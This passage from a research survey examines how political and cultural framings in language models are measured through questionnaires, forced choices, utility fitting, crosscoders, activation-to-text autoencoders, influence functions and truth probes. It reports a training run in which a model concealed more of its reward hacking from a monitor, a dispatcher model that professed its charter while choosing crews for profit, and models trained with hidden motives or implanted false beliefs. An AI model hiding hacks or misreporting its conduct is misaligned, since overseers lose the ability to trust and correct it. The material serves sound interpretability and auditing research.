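Some respondents give high ratings to everything. To remove this tendency, the researchers rescaled each respondent's ratings to have an average of zero and the same spread. They then calculated the cosine similarity between a model and a person:

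similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

where aᵢ is the model's rescaled rating of item i and bᵢ is the person's. The result is 1 if the two patterns of ratings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

On both surveys, the models' answers were closer to those of American participants than to those of Chinese participants, wherever the models were made. On the World Values Survey, the average similarity was 0.30 higher for American participants, and this gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American models. On the moral questionnaire, the gap was about 0.18, with no detectable difference between Chinese and American models.

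Haslett and colleagues also varied the language of the questions and told some models that they were Chinese or American. Asking in the participants' language raised the similarity by 0.04 on the World Values Survey and 0.02 on the moral questionnaire. Telling the model that it had the participants' nationality raised it by 0.04 and 0.01. These effects were statistically significant but small compared with the gaps.

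A few subjects account for much of the difference. Models and Americans gave their highest moral ratings to care, while Chinese participants gave it average ratings. Models and Americans also judged homosexuality and casual sex more justifiable than Chinese participants did, and corporal punishment less so. The researchers suggest three possible causes but did not test them: the amount of English text online, training on the output of American models, and post-training for harmlessness, which resembles the survey's idea of care.

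The results are compatible with the evidence that Chinese models favour Beijing's positions, because the 19 World Values questions concern personal ethics. The researchers left out questions that lacked Chinese answers, including some about political regimes. A model could answer questions about divorce as Americans do and still take Beijing's position on Taiwan. The main comparison also excludes five of the 20 models because they always refused some of the World Values questions.

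A model's answers can be closer to Americans' than to Chinese people's and still be far from both. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, told five models to answer 180 opinion questions as people from each of 15 countries would. Even with prompts optimised for the task, the models' answers were on average 1.94 times as far from the human answers as the countries' answers were from one another. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) reports that models' answers for different countries clustered near the middle of the scale. A country whose people give moderate answers may therefore appear well represented by accident.

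### The same question in several languages

Comparisons between languages, like the Chinese and English audits, measure how much the answers differ but do not show which answer is one-sided. A translation can also make a statement stronger or weaker, and a model that understands a language poorly may give erratic answers that look like different values.

A close match between languages can also mislead. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) found that GPT-4o ranked possible outcomes similarly in seven languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Russian. But the outcomes included a devastating asteroid impact and receiving a kayak. A model that prefers the kayak to the asteroid in every language will produce a high correlation across the whole list, even if its answers to a few disputed political questions change completely.

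### Forced choices

A forced choice requires a model to pick from a fixed set of answers with no neutral option. The Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz, has 62 statements, each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A weighted sum of the answers places the respondent on one scale from left to right and another from libertarian to authoritarian.

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found that ten of 12 earlier studies using the Political Compass Test had instructed models to choose one of the answers. Without that instruction, none of the ten models it tested gave a valid answer to every statement. The most compliant model gave valid answers to 76% of the statements, and four models, including three versions of GPT, gave none. Adding threats such as "or I will lose my job" made some models more compliant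 and others less.

Small changes in wording also changed the results. Asking a Mistral model how it "perceives" each statement, instead of asking for its "perspective", moved its position on the left–right scale (−10 to 10) from −3.6 to −6.0. For both models tested this way, rewording the question moved the result by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test. GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements across ten wordings. But both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart throughout, so the direction of their leaning was much more stable than its size.

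Researchers still use the test. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends it as a consistent basis for comparing many models, partly because earlier work found that models lean the same way on different political tests. It acknowledges that the results describe positions on this test rather than unconstrained political reasoning. Agreement between tests is weaker support for using this one if they all force the model to choose an answer.

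Khan and colleagues found similar problems in newer models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the number of an option instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted a model's average answer by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data. If changing the layout shifts a model's answers by more than countries typically differ, we can't tell which country the model resembles from its answers in one layout.

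### Free answers scored afterwards

Researchers can let a model write freely, rather than choose from fixed options, and then label its answers. Bhatia and colleagues did this, classifying answers as supportive, neutral or opposed. Asking for free-form answers is closer to how people use chatbots. Röttger and colleagues found that models' positions changed again when they responded freely to the political statements.

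Scoring such answers is harder. Röttger and colleagues read 100 responses that were invalid on the Political Compass Test. In 95, the model said it could not express an opinion. But 63 gave arguments for both sides, 22 gave them for one side, and only six refused outright. A response can therefore disclaim any opinion and still favour one side through the arguments it includes. Two of the researchers initially disagreed on how to label 18 of the 100. Many studies score answers with a judge model, which may have framings of its own.

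### Preferences inferred from many choices

A single answer can result from how the question happens to be worded, so Mazeika and colleagues looked for a pattern across thousands of choices. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive $500,000" or a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The model had to answer A or B. They repeated each question, usually ten times, and swapped the order of the outcomes.

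They then fitted a utility to each outcome, a number that represents how much the model favours it. In their version, called a Thurstonian model, the utility U(x) of an outcome x varies randomly around an average μ(x) with variance σ²(x). The probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time. Asking about every pair would take 124,750 comparisons, so the researchers concentrated on pairs whose utilities seemed close or that they had sampled little.

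A good fit means that one consistent ranking can summarise the choices. The fit improved with model size. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Utilities were also more similar among more capable models. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping pretraining data explains this, but they did not test it by varying the data.

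Their best-known result concerns human lives. For each country, they fitted the curve

U(N) = a ln N + b

where N is the number of lives, and worked out how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives were equivalent to one Japanese life.

This calculation can turn a modest preference into a large exchange rate. If two countries' curves have the same slope a and their values of b differ by d, the exchange rate is e^(d/a). For example, if a is 0.2, d is 0.46 and the two variances add up to 1, the exchange rate is about 10, even though the model would choose one life in the favoured country over one life in the other only 68% of the time.

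Khan and colleagues retested GPT-4o with 11 countries from the original analysis. When they let it rate its preference on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it chose "no preference" for every pair of countries. When they removed the midpoint, it again favoured some countries over others. They conclude that the unequal values come largely from how the question is asked.

Mazeika and colleagues' data provide a partial reply, because models can express indifference in a forced choice by picking the same letter in both orders. When GPT-4o was offered $3,000 or a car, it answered A whichever came first. It always chose the money when the amount was $10,000, and always chose the car when it was $1,000. Averaging over the two orders turns "always A" into an even split, and the utilities fit the choices better when the researchers do this. If GPT-4o were indifferent between lives in different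 countries, it could have picked the same letter in both orders for those questions too.

The neutral answers may also reflect what post-training taught the model to say about the value of human life. Mazeika and colleagues expected GPT-4o to deny favouring one country's people if asked outright. The two formats therefore support different descriptions of the same model, and asking more questions in either format won't settle which description is better. It would be more useful to test whether the forced ranking predicts decisions in a practical task, such as dividing medical supplies between countries, which neither study did.

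### What repeated paraphrases can fix

Later designs answer part of the objection by varying the wording of each question. Ceron and colleagues used 72 wordings of each policy statement, so the result could not depend on a single verb. Lopez-Sola and colleagues reworded all 18 statements of the inventory and gave the new version to each of the eight models ten times. The 32 average scores (four scales for each model) correlated at 0.99 with the originals and differed from them by 0.15 points on average, much less than the differences between people. The close match also makes it unlikely that the models were reciting answers to a published questionnaire.

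The rewording was sometimes slight. "On the whole, the world is a dangerous place" became "Taken overall, the world is a dangerous place". More importantly, the models still had to choose one of the same six phrases. Mazeika and colleagues similarly varied the punctuation, phrasing and option labels of their questions and found stable utilities, but every version forced a choice between two outcomes. Paraphrasing can show that a result doesn't depend on one sentence, but not that it would hold if the models could choose a neutral option or answer freely. Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models in the format of a particular use, such as writing an article, and limiting the conclusions to that use.

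### What models say and what they do

Even a stable answer might not predict behaviour. Baines and colleagues' dispatcher still endorsed its charter in conversation while usually choosing crews for profit. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time when asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. This shows some consistency between two kinds of answer, but the models did not have to act on either.

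Lopez-Sola and colleagues compared changes in the 42-question survey with changes in how safely models responded to dangerous requests. Under different system prompts, models that moved towards a relative moral standard also gave more safe responses, with a correlation of 0.66. However, this was the strongest of 39 correlations. The same shift was also associated with more refusals of harmless requests, so the correlation may partly reflect a general tendency to refuse.

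Training can also widen the gap between what a model reports and what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4% (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). If the signs of hacking rose in proportion to the number of hacks, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

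The run was small and not part of any production model. In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that penalising the reasoning reduced those mentions. Penalising partisan statements might similarly produce a model that answers a questionnaire neutrally but still selects one-sided facts when writing an article.

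## Finding framings inside a model and in its training documents

Researchers can look for leanings that a model's answers don't reveal by examining its activations or the documents it was trained on. Reading activations requires the model's weights, and tracing an answer to documents also requires the training text, so most of this work uses open models or is done by the companies that built the models.

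### A shared dictionary for two models

A crosscoder breaks down the activations of two models into a shared list of features, called a dictionary. Each feature is a direction in the activations that tends to represent one recurring thing in the text, such as floating islands or legal deadlines. Unlike a probe, a crosscoder needs no labelled examples. It compares how the two models represent the same text, whereas the log-ratio score described earlier compares what they are likely to write.

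Researchers run the same text through both models and record a pair of activations for each token. For each pair, the crosscoder gives every feature i a strength fᵢ, which is zero for all but a small number of features, and rebuilds the activations as

activations of model A ≈ Σ fᵢ aᵢ

activations of model B ≈ Σ fᵢ bᵢ

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the directions that represent feature i in the two models. Training reduces the squared error of both reconstructions together.

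If a feature matters only to model A, its direction in model B should be close to zero. Researchers can measure this with the ratio

‖aᵢ‖ / (‖aᵢ‖ + ‖bᵢ‖)

where the bars stand for the length of the direction. The ratio is 1 for a feature found only in A, 0.5 for one that both models share equally and 0 for one found only in B. However, training favours shared features, because a feature that reduces the error for both models is worth more than one that helps with a single model.

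Jiralerspong and Bricken (February 2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, avoided this problem by reserving 5% of the dictionary for each model and fixing the other model's directions at zero for those features. They reported the first use of crosscoders on models with different architectures. They mainly compared the instruction-following versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, using 100 million pairs of activations, half from web text and half from chatbot conversations. The dictionary had 131,072 features, with about 200 active at a time, and the reconstructions accounted for 82% of the variation in the activations.

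A feature starts as an unnamed list of numbers, so the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.1 the ten passages that activated each feature most strongly and had it describe what they had in common. Claude also flagged features that might involve censorship, bias, deception or other concerning behaviour, and the researchers examined those further.

### The Communist Party and American exceptionalism

Researchers use steering to test what a feature does. While the model is writing, they change its activations x at every token to

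x + α s d

where d is the feature's direction, s is the highest strength the feature reached in the crosscoder's training text, and α is a number they choose. A positive α adds the feature to whatever the model was already representing, and a negative α pushes the other way.

Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party among those reserved for Qwen. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. With positive steering it produced propaganda, and with negative steering it gave a more truthful answer. Narrower features concerned Taiwan's sovereignty, Hong Kong's political status and the dispute over whether Chinese loans trap poorer countries in debt. Llama's features included one for American exceptionalism, the belief that the United States is superior to other countries and has a special mission. Positive steering turned a balanced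 answer about the United States into a strong assertion of its superiority.

The evidence that these features affect ordinary answers is stronger for Qwen than for Llama. Suppressing the Party feature changed Qwen's usual refusal, so the feature probably contributes to it. Llama's usual answer was already balanced, and negative steering with the exceptionalism feature had no interpretable effect. Llama contains a direction that can produce claims of American superiority, but the experiment gives little reason to think this direction shapes its normal answers. The steering was also very strong. An α of 1 already matches a feature's natural maximum, and the tests went up to 4 for the Party feature and 10 for the exceptionalism feature.

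To check whether the features represented propaganda or national pride in general, Jiralerspong and Bricken steered the models while asking about other countries. Qwen still started writing about the Chinese Communist Party and Llama about American exceptionalism, which suggests that each feature is tied to one country.

This test can't show whether a feature represents an attitude towards a country or only the country as a topic, because strong steering can make a model talk about a feature's subject whatever the question. When the researchers steered Llama with the feature for floating islands and asked what was on its mind, it called itself a floating island resort. The questions about China and the United States give better evidence of an attitude, because the slant of the answers changed while their subject stayed the same.

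A second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, found another Party feature in the DeepSeek model. This is only a partial replication, because DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3 8B. GPT-OSS had a feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. When that feature was turned up, the model refused on copyright grounds to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Earlier research had led Jiralerspong and Bricken to expect the political features but not the copyright one, so the copyright feature is better evidence that the method can find unexpected features.

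### Checks and failures

To test whether a feature was exclusive to one model, the researchers trained a separate linear map between the two models' activations and used it to translate the feature into the other model. They steered both models with it, and Claude rated how similar the effects were. All the political features received the maximum exclusivity score of 5, meaning that steering the other model with the translated feature had no similar effect. In another test with 30 prompts for each feature, the exceptionalism feature had no effect on Qwen's ratings and the Party feature had almost none on Llama's.

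A score can be high even when the other model has the concept. Llama, for example, can presumably describe the Chinese government's positions. Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that Qwen represents alignment with the Party along a distinct direction that has no linear counterpart in Llama.

They trained the new type of crosscoder five times on Llama and Qwen, varying the random starting point and the share of reserved features. The Party feature appeared in all five runs, but the American one appeared in four and the narrower Chinese ones in two or three, so a single run can miss a real difference between the models.

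The method also produces false positives. In a simulation with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of two artificial models, the new crosscoder recovered more of those 102 than the standard design did. But it also mislabelled more shared concepts as exclusive and learned more features that matched no concept. In the real models, most features labelled exclusive did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. Some had a clear subject, such as a Llama feature for conflicts involving Native Americans, but steering with them had no consistent effect. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend crosscoders for initial screening, followed by other tests.

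Two limitations matter particularly for framings. A search for differences will miss anything the two models share. Haslett and colleagues found that Chinese and American models both gave moral judgements closer to Americans', and a crosscoder would probably class the source of that similarity as a shared feature. The screening also relied on Claude at nearly every step, with about 500,000 queries per experiment, and the researchers checked 25 of its similarity ratings by hand. Claude might not have flagged a slant that it treats as neutral.

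Researchers may sometimes be able to use a network's individual neurons instead of training a dictionary. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that selected neurons steered open models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. They also examined methods for making a model "unlearn" hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of these methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Training a model to stop expressing a framing could also hide the framing without removing it, although they did not test this.

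### Translating activations into text

A feature's label usually describes a single theme, whereas a natural language autoencoder describes a model's whole activation at one token in several sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one built from two copies of the model being studied. One copy, the verbaliser, writes a description of an activation. The other, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction.

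This objective does not require descriptions to be true or even readable. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries of text written by Claude Opus 4.5, and used a penalty to keep the verbaliser's later descriptions readable. After training on the summaries alone, the reconstructions accounted for 30–40% of the variation in the activations. This rose to 60–80% after full training.

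The descriptions have some connection to what a model does next. While Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyming couplet, a description of its activations at the end of the first line mentioned "rabbit" as the coming rhyme. The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. This changed the rhyme about half the time.

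The descriptions also include invented details, such as quoted phrases that appear nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme was usually right even when the details were wrong. This is a serious weakness for studying framings, because the theme may matter less than the details. A description of how a model represents a passage on the 1857 rebellion could correctly mention colonial rule but include an invented judgement that the rebels were criminals. A reader could not detect that error by checking the passage, as they could with an invented quotation.

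Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. Automated auditors given text descriptions of the model's activations identified the motive in 12–15% of attempts, without access to the training data that had created it. With other tools, they succeeded in fewer than 3%. Generating the descriptions takes a lot of compute, because each activation needs hundreds of tokens.

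Tools that need less computation give less detail. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced one such tool, the Jacobian lens, which lists concepts that a model is ready to put into words at a given point. It uses a single linear map for each layer, which researchers calculate by averaging over many positions in a text. Some positions add mostly noise, and *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes an improved version that largely discards them.

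Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritizes this kind of work over its older aim of fully explaining how networks compute. One reason, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their outputs may catch fewer problems. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. Natural language autoencoders can so far do only part of this monitoring. Anthropic calls them impractical for large-scale monitoring during training, and its researchers try to confirm the autoencoders' descriptions by other methods before fully trusting them.

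### The influence of one document

None of these tools identifies the documents that a framing came from. An influence function estimates how a model's loss on a query would change if one training document counted for slightly more. Suppose training has found the weights with the lowest average loss. The influence of a document z on a query q is then

−∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Reading from right to left:

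- ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the training document. It has one number for each weight in the model, giving how fast the loss on z would rise if that weight increased. Learning from z pushes the weights in the opposite direction, which is where the minus sign comes from.
- H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian, the table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves around its minimum. It converts the push into a movement of the weights. The movement is small where the rest of the corpus holds the weights firmly in place and large where it doesn't.
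- ∇L(q) is the gradient of the loss on the query. Multiplying by it gives the effect of that movement on the query.

A negative result means that giving z more weight would make the text of the query more probable.

In the earlier example, 700 of 1,000 passages call the events of 1857 a "mutiny" and 300 call them an "uprising". If a model has a single weight, the log odds of "mutiny", then at the minimum of the training loss the gradient is 0.7 for "uprising" and −0.3 for "mutiny", and the Hessian is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. With the word "uprising" as the query, a passage with "uprising" has an influence of −0.7 × 0.7/0.21, or −2.33, and a passage with "mutiny" has an influence of −0.7 × (−0.3)/0.21, or +1. Each passage is a thousandth of the corpus, so removing one "uprising" passage should raise the loss on "uprising" by 0.00233. Retraining on the other 999 passages would raise it by 0.00234.

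This calculation is impossible for a real language model. The Hessian of a model with 8 billion weights has 64 billion billion entries, and large models generally don't reach the minimum that the formula assumes. Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026), in *Small edits, large models*, used two more practical methods:

- TrackStar ranks documents by how closely their gradients align with the query's gradient. It can handle models with billions of weights and a corpus of more than 160 billion tokens, which is still only about 1% of the 15 trillion that a leading model may train on.
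- MAGIC works backwards through every step of a training run to estimate how the loss on the query would change without a given document. It needs a record of the whole run, and the researchers applied it to a short fine-tuning run rather than to pretraining.

Other methods retrain a model on many different subsets of the data, but they require hundreds or thousands of training runs.

### 125 edits to Wikipedia

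The Pro-Animal Wikipedians are volunteers who add sourced passages on animal welfare to articles on subjects such as restaurant chains, supermarkets and politicians. Their edits follow Wikipedia's rules but deliberately give animal welfare more prominence, so they are a real-world example of framing by selection. Brazilek and colleagues studied 125 of these edits on 115 pages and present such editing as a cheap way for advocates to influence AI. Gnauck belongs to the Pro-Animal Wikipedians.

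For the TrackStar test, the researchers took 36 sections on animal welfare and paired each with another section of the same article, such as a company's history. For each of 80 queries about animal welfare, they used Llama 3.1 8B to rank all 72 sections by how closely their gradients aligned with the query's. The volunteers' sections on animal welfare filled 68% of the top five places, compared with the 50% expected by chance. For 90 other queries about the same companies and people, such as how many stores a supermarket has, those sections filled 52%.

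The MAGIC test used 118 of the edited sections and 118 random chunks of Wikipedia text. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on all 236 documents in five different random orders. Each time, the ten documents with the most influence on the animal-welfare queries all came from the volunteers, compared with four to six of the top ten for the other queries. The researchers also left out groups of documents and compared the results with MAGIC's predictions. The predicted ranking was right in every run.

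Finally, they trained one copy of the smaller Llama on the edited sections and another on the random chunks. The table gives each model's perplexity (e raised to the average loss per token), where lower values mean better predictions.

| Model | Animal-welfare text | Other Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3.2 1B | 11.9 | 15.5 |
| Trained on the edited sections | 8.4 | 16.1 |
| Trained on the random chunks | 12.4 | 11.4 |

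The model trained on the edits had 32% lower perplexity on animal-welfare text than the one trained on random chunks, and 29% lower than the original model. The study's abstract describes the test text as "held-out", but according to its methods section, the models were tested on the same two sets of text used to train them. If the methods section is right, some of the improvement is memorisation.

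In all three tests, text about a supermarket's treatment of hens helped a model predict text about that subject, but the tests don't show that the volunteers' framing had any effect. The study did not include passages on animal welfare by other writers, so a trade magazine's defence of cages might have scored just as well. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge that they measured prediction, not what a chatbot says in conversation.

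Brazilek and Dunn note that perplexity does not separate familiarity with a subject from a stance on it. They also found that attribution to single documents was unstable for closely matched passages, because the difference between the two passages' gradients was mostly noise. Framing usually has to be studied with such passages, which share their facts but differ in their wording. For these reasons, the follow-up study on moral assertions and concrete details, which Brazilek also led, avoided both methods.

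The two studies' findings about style differ but may not conflict. In the Wikipedia study, the most influential edits gave concrete, dated details, such as a restaurant group's promise to stop using eggs from caged hens and a charity's criticism of its slow progress. In the later study, concrete sensory detail, such as a description of cold steel, weakened the preference for animal welfare. These are different kinds of detail, and a passage can help a model predict a question about hens without changing which answer it favours.

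Brazilek and colleagues argue that the edits have already shaped how leading models treat animal welfare. They estimate that the effect would be only two to five times weaker in such models, because developers repeat Wikipedia text during training and other sources report the same facts. But they reached this estimate by comparing the sizes of pretraining corpora, and the edits made up half the documents in the fine-tuning experiments. If each of the 118 sections were 500 tokens long and appeared nine times in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, they would account for about one token in 28 million. The study does not establish an effect on any leading model, though the edits may still matter for questions that few other sources cover, such as one restaurant chain's egg policy.

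### From a feature to its source

The Wikipedia study started with known documents but could not show a change in stance. The crosscoder study found that Qwen represents alignment with the Party and that changing this representation changes the answers, but Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about where the representation came from. It could have come from scripted news in the corpus, as the experiment on Llama 2 suggests, or from Alibaba's post-training. Steering would work equally well in either case, so it cannot show which source is responsible.

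Attribution alone wouldn't establish where a framing came from. A high score for a newspaper article means that the article helps predict a certain answer, but thousands of similar articles might have taught the model the same thing without it. When a framing runs through much of the corpus, any single document may have almost no influence, even if the documents are decisive together. To establish the origin, researchers would have to remove or replace the whole group of documents and train the model again.

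When researchers have access to the training data, they can sometimes combine the two approaches. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English messages in other languages. In one case, it replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka, and still did so when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the drink to champagne. Descriptions of its activations suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to search the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language. Outside researchers can't search this way for the sources of the two national features, because neither Alibaba nor Meta has released the full training data for these models.

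## Whether a model's internal signal for truth goes beyond its sources

Tracing a framing to its source documents would not show whether those documents are right. To correct a one-sided account, developers need a standard that doesn't come from the same text. The model itself might contain one, since a truth probe can often detect from a model's activations that a statement is false even while the model is asserting it. Developers could use this signal to find claims that the model learned from unreliable text, provided that it tracks what is true. If it only tracks what the sources accept, the probe will label the sources' errors as true.

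### How a truth probe works

Much of the research on truth probes builds on Marks and Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). They collected short, uncontroversial statements, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", and recorded the activations of Meta's Llama 2 models at the full stop after each one. Their simplest probe uses the direction

θ = μ₁ − μ₀

where μ₁ is the average activation over the true statements and μ₀ the average over the false ones. For a new statement with activations x, measured from the overall average, the probe's probability of "true" is

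1/(1 + e^(−θ·x))

This rises as x moves along θ, from the false average towards the true one.

Marks and Tegmark also tried harder tests than classifying more statements of the same kind. Probes trained only on comparisons of numbers classified translations of Spanish words as correct or incorrect with more than 95% accuracy in the two larger models. The researchers then used negated statements to check whether the probes simply detected probable text. After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest model assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, although that makes the statement false. Probes trained to separate likely text from unlikely text did worse than chance at telling true statements from false ones on some datasets of negated statements.

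The researchers also added the direction θ to the activations of false statements to test whether the model would label them true. They scored the effect from 0 (no change) to 1 (as confident as the model is about true statements). A direction derived from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85 in the 13-billion-weight model and 0.81 in the 70-billion-weight model. But a direction derived from likely and unlikely text, without truth labels, scored 0.70 and 0.68, so this test separates truth from likelihood less well.

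The signal comes from pretraining rather than from fitting the probe. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, fitted probes to Llama 3.1 8B and to a copy with random weights. The AUROC, which is the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, was 1.0 for the trained model and between 0.50 and 0.58 for the copy. The signal is less consistent in weaker models. In Llama 2 7B, probes trained on affirmative statements did no better than chance on negated ones for any of the six topics tested, but in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct they beat chance on all six.

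### Two hypotheses with the same test scores

On the truth hypothesis, the signal tracks whether a statement is true. On the accepted-belief hypothesis, it tracks whether the texts that the model learned from generally treat the statement as true. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their uncontroversial statements can't separate truth from what is "commonly believed". The hypotheses make different predictions only where the sources are wrong:

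| Statement | True? | Accepted by recent sources? | Score if the signal tracks truth | Score if it tracks acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes | High | High |
| A luminiferous ether transmits light | No | No | Low | Low |
| An error that most sources repeat | No | Yes | Low | High |
| A fact that most sources deny | Yes | No | High | Low |

Larger test sets of the usual kind don't help, because their labels come from the same body of accepted knowledge. Suppose researchers use reference works to label 1,000 statements, and the works are wrong about ten of them. A probe that always matches accepted belief would score 100%, while one that always matches the truth would score 99%, because the test would count its correct answers on those ten statements as mistakes.

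*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) described this difficulty in general terms, using an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI system predicts what the vault's camera will show after any series of actions. Some series would let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a picture of it. To predict that picture correctly, the system must somehow represent the theft. The developers therefore train another component, the reporter, to use the system's internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train it only on cases where people know the answer.

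Training could produce either a "direct translator", a reporter that converts what the system represents into human terms, or a "human simulator", a reporter that works out what a person would conclude from the video. Both give the right answer in every training case, so they have the same loss. But when a theft fools the camera, only the direct translator reports it. If people mislabel even one training case, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces the mistake.

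The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a reporter rewarded for more variable answers could still fail to reveal what happened. The reason for such a reward is that a person who sees the same picture gives the same answer whether or not the diamond is there. But the reporter could vary its answers by using the system's internal state as a source of random numbers, picking one of the situations that a person would consider possible, and answering as if it were real.

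A truth probe is a very simple reporter, and it faces an extra problem. Christiano and colleagues assume that the system represents the theft, but a language model whose sources all repeat an error may not represent the correct answer, so even a perfect reporter could not report it.

### A truth signal learned from frequency

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, showed how next-word prediction could produce a truth signal. They trained small transformers on sequences that each paired two subjects with attributes, as in "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". In a share ρ of the sequences, both attributes were correct, and in the rest, both were random. A network that notices a wrong first attribute can therefore predict the second one better by becoming less confident. With very many possible attributes, knowing which kind of sequence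 it is reading lowers the loss on the second attribute by

−ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ)

This is 0.693 nats when half the sequences are correct and 0.056 when 99% are. Even at 99%, a one-layer network developed the signal. It memorised the facts within about 1,000 training batches, and a probe could separate true sequences from false ones after about 7,500.

In this experiment, the "true" attribute is the one that most often follows a subject. If 99% of the sequences had paired France with Rome, the network would have represented Rome as the true answer. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore describe the truth that language models encode as consistency with most of their training examples. The toy network is far simpler than a real language model, but Llama 3 8B showed a related effect, giving the correct answer a probability about 4.6 times lower after two false sentences than after true ones.

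Such a signal could still go somewhat beyond a majority vote. It groups claims that tend to occur together, so a minority claim found mostly in otherwise accurate texts might be grouped with true ones. This would work only if writers who are reliable on other subjects were also reliable on the disputed one.

Experiments that add false documents to a large model's training support the accepted-belief hypothesis more directly. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated one false claim as fact, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They did this for 24 claims, including one that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. Afterwards, the model's activations for the false claim often resembled those for facts it knew. Stating the claim in a prompt did not have this effect.

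The exceptions were claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. Its activations for such claims could also still be told apart from those for genuine knowledge. The signal therefore seems to depend partly on how well a claim fits everything else the model has learned.

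The probe that Kumar and colleagues used similarly favoured whichever account of AI users a model had been fine-tuned on. They had trained it only on statements about cities and Spanish words, and it still separated ordinary truths from falsehoods in the fine-tuned models, with a median AUROC of 0.96. When they negated the claims about users, the scores reversed as they should in all 12 testable cases. Evidently the probe still worked and the model's representation of users had changed.

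### Statements that past eras believed

Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether past acceptance alone raises a statement's score. For each of the 15 personas in their role-play study, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 120 false statements that people believed in the persona's time ("era-believed") and 120 false statements on similar topics that would have seemed false even then ("era-false").

The researchers trained a truth probe for Llama 3.3 70B on 800 true and 800 false statements from Marks and Tegmark's datasets. The probe gave an average score of +0.41 to true statements that the persona would also have accepted, −1.10 to era-believed statements and −0.97 to era-false ones, so past acceptance did not raise the score.

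A second probe, trained to separate era-believed from era-false statements, was right 95.2% of the time. The model therefore distinguishes what an era accepted from what it rejected, but along a different direction from truth. The cosine similarity between the two probes' directions was −0.003. For two random directions, it would typically differ from zero by about 0.023.

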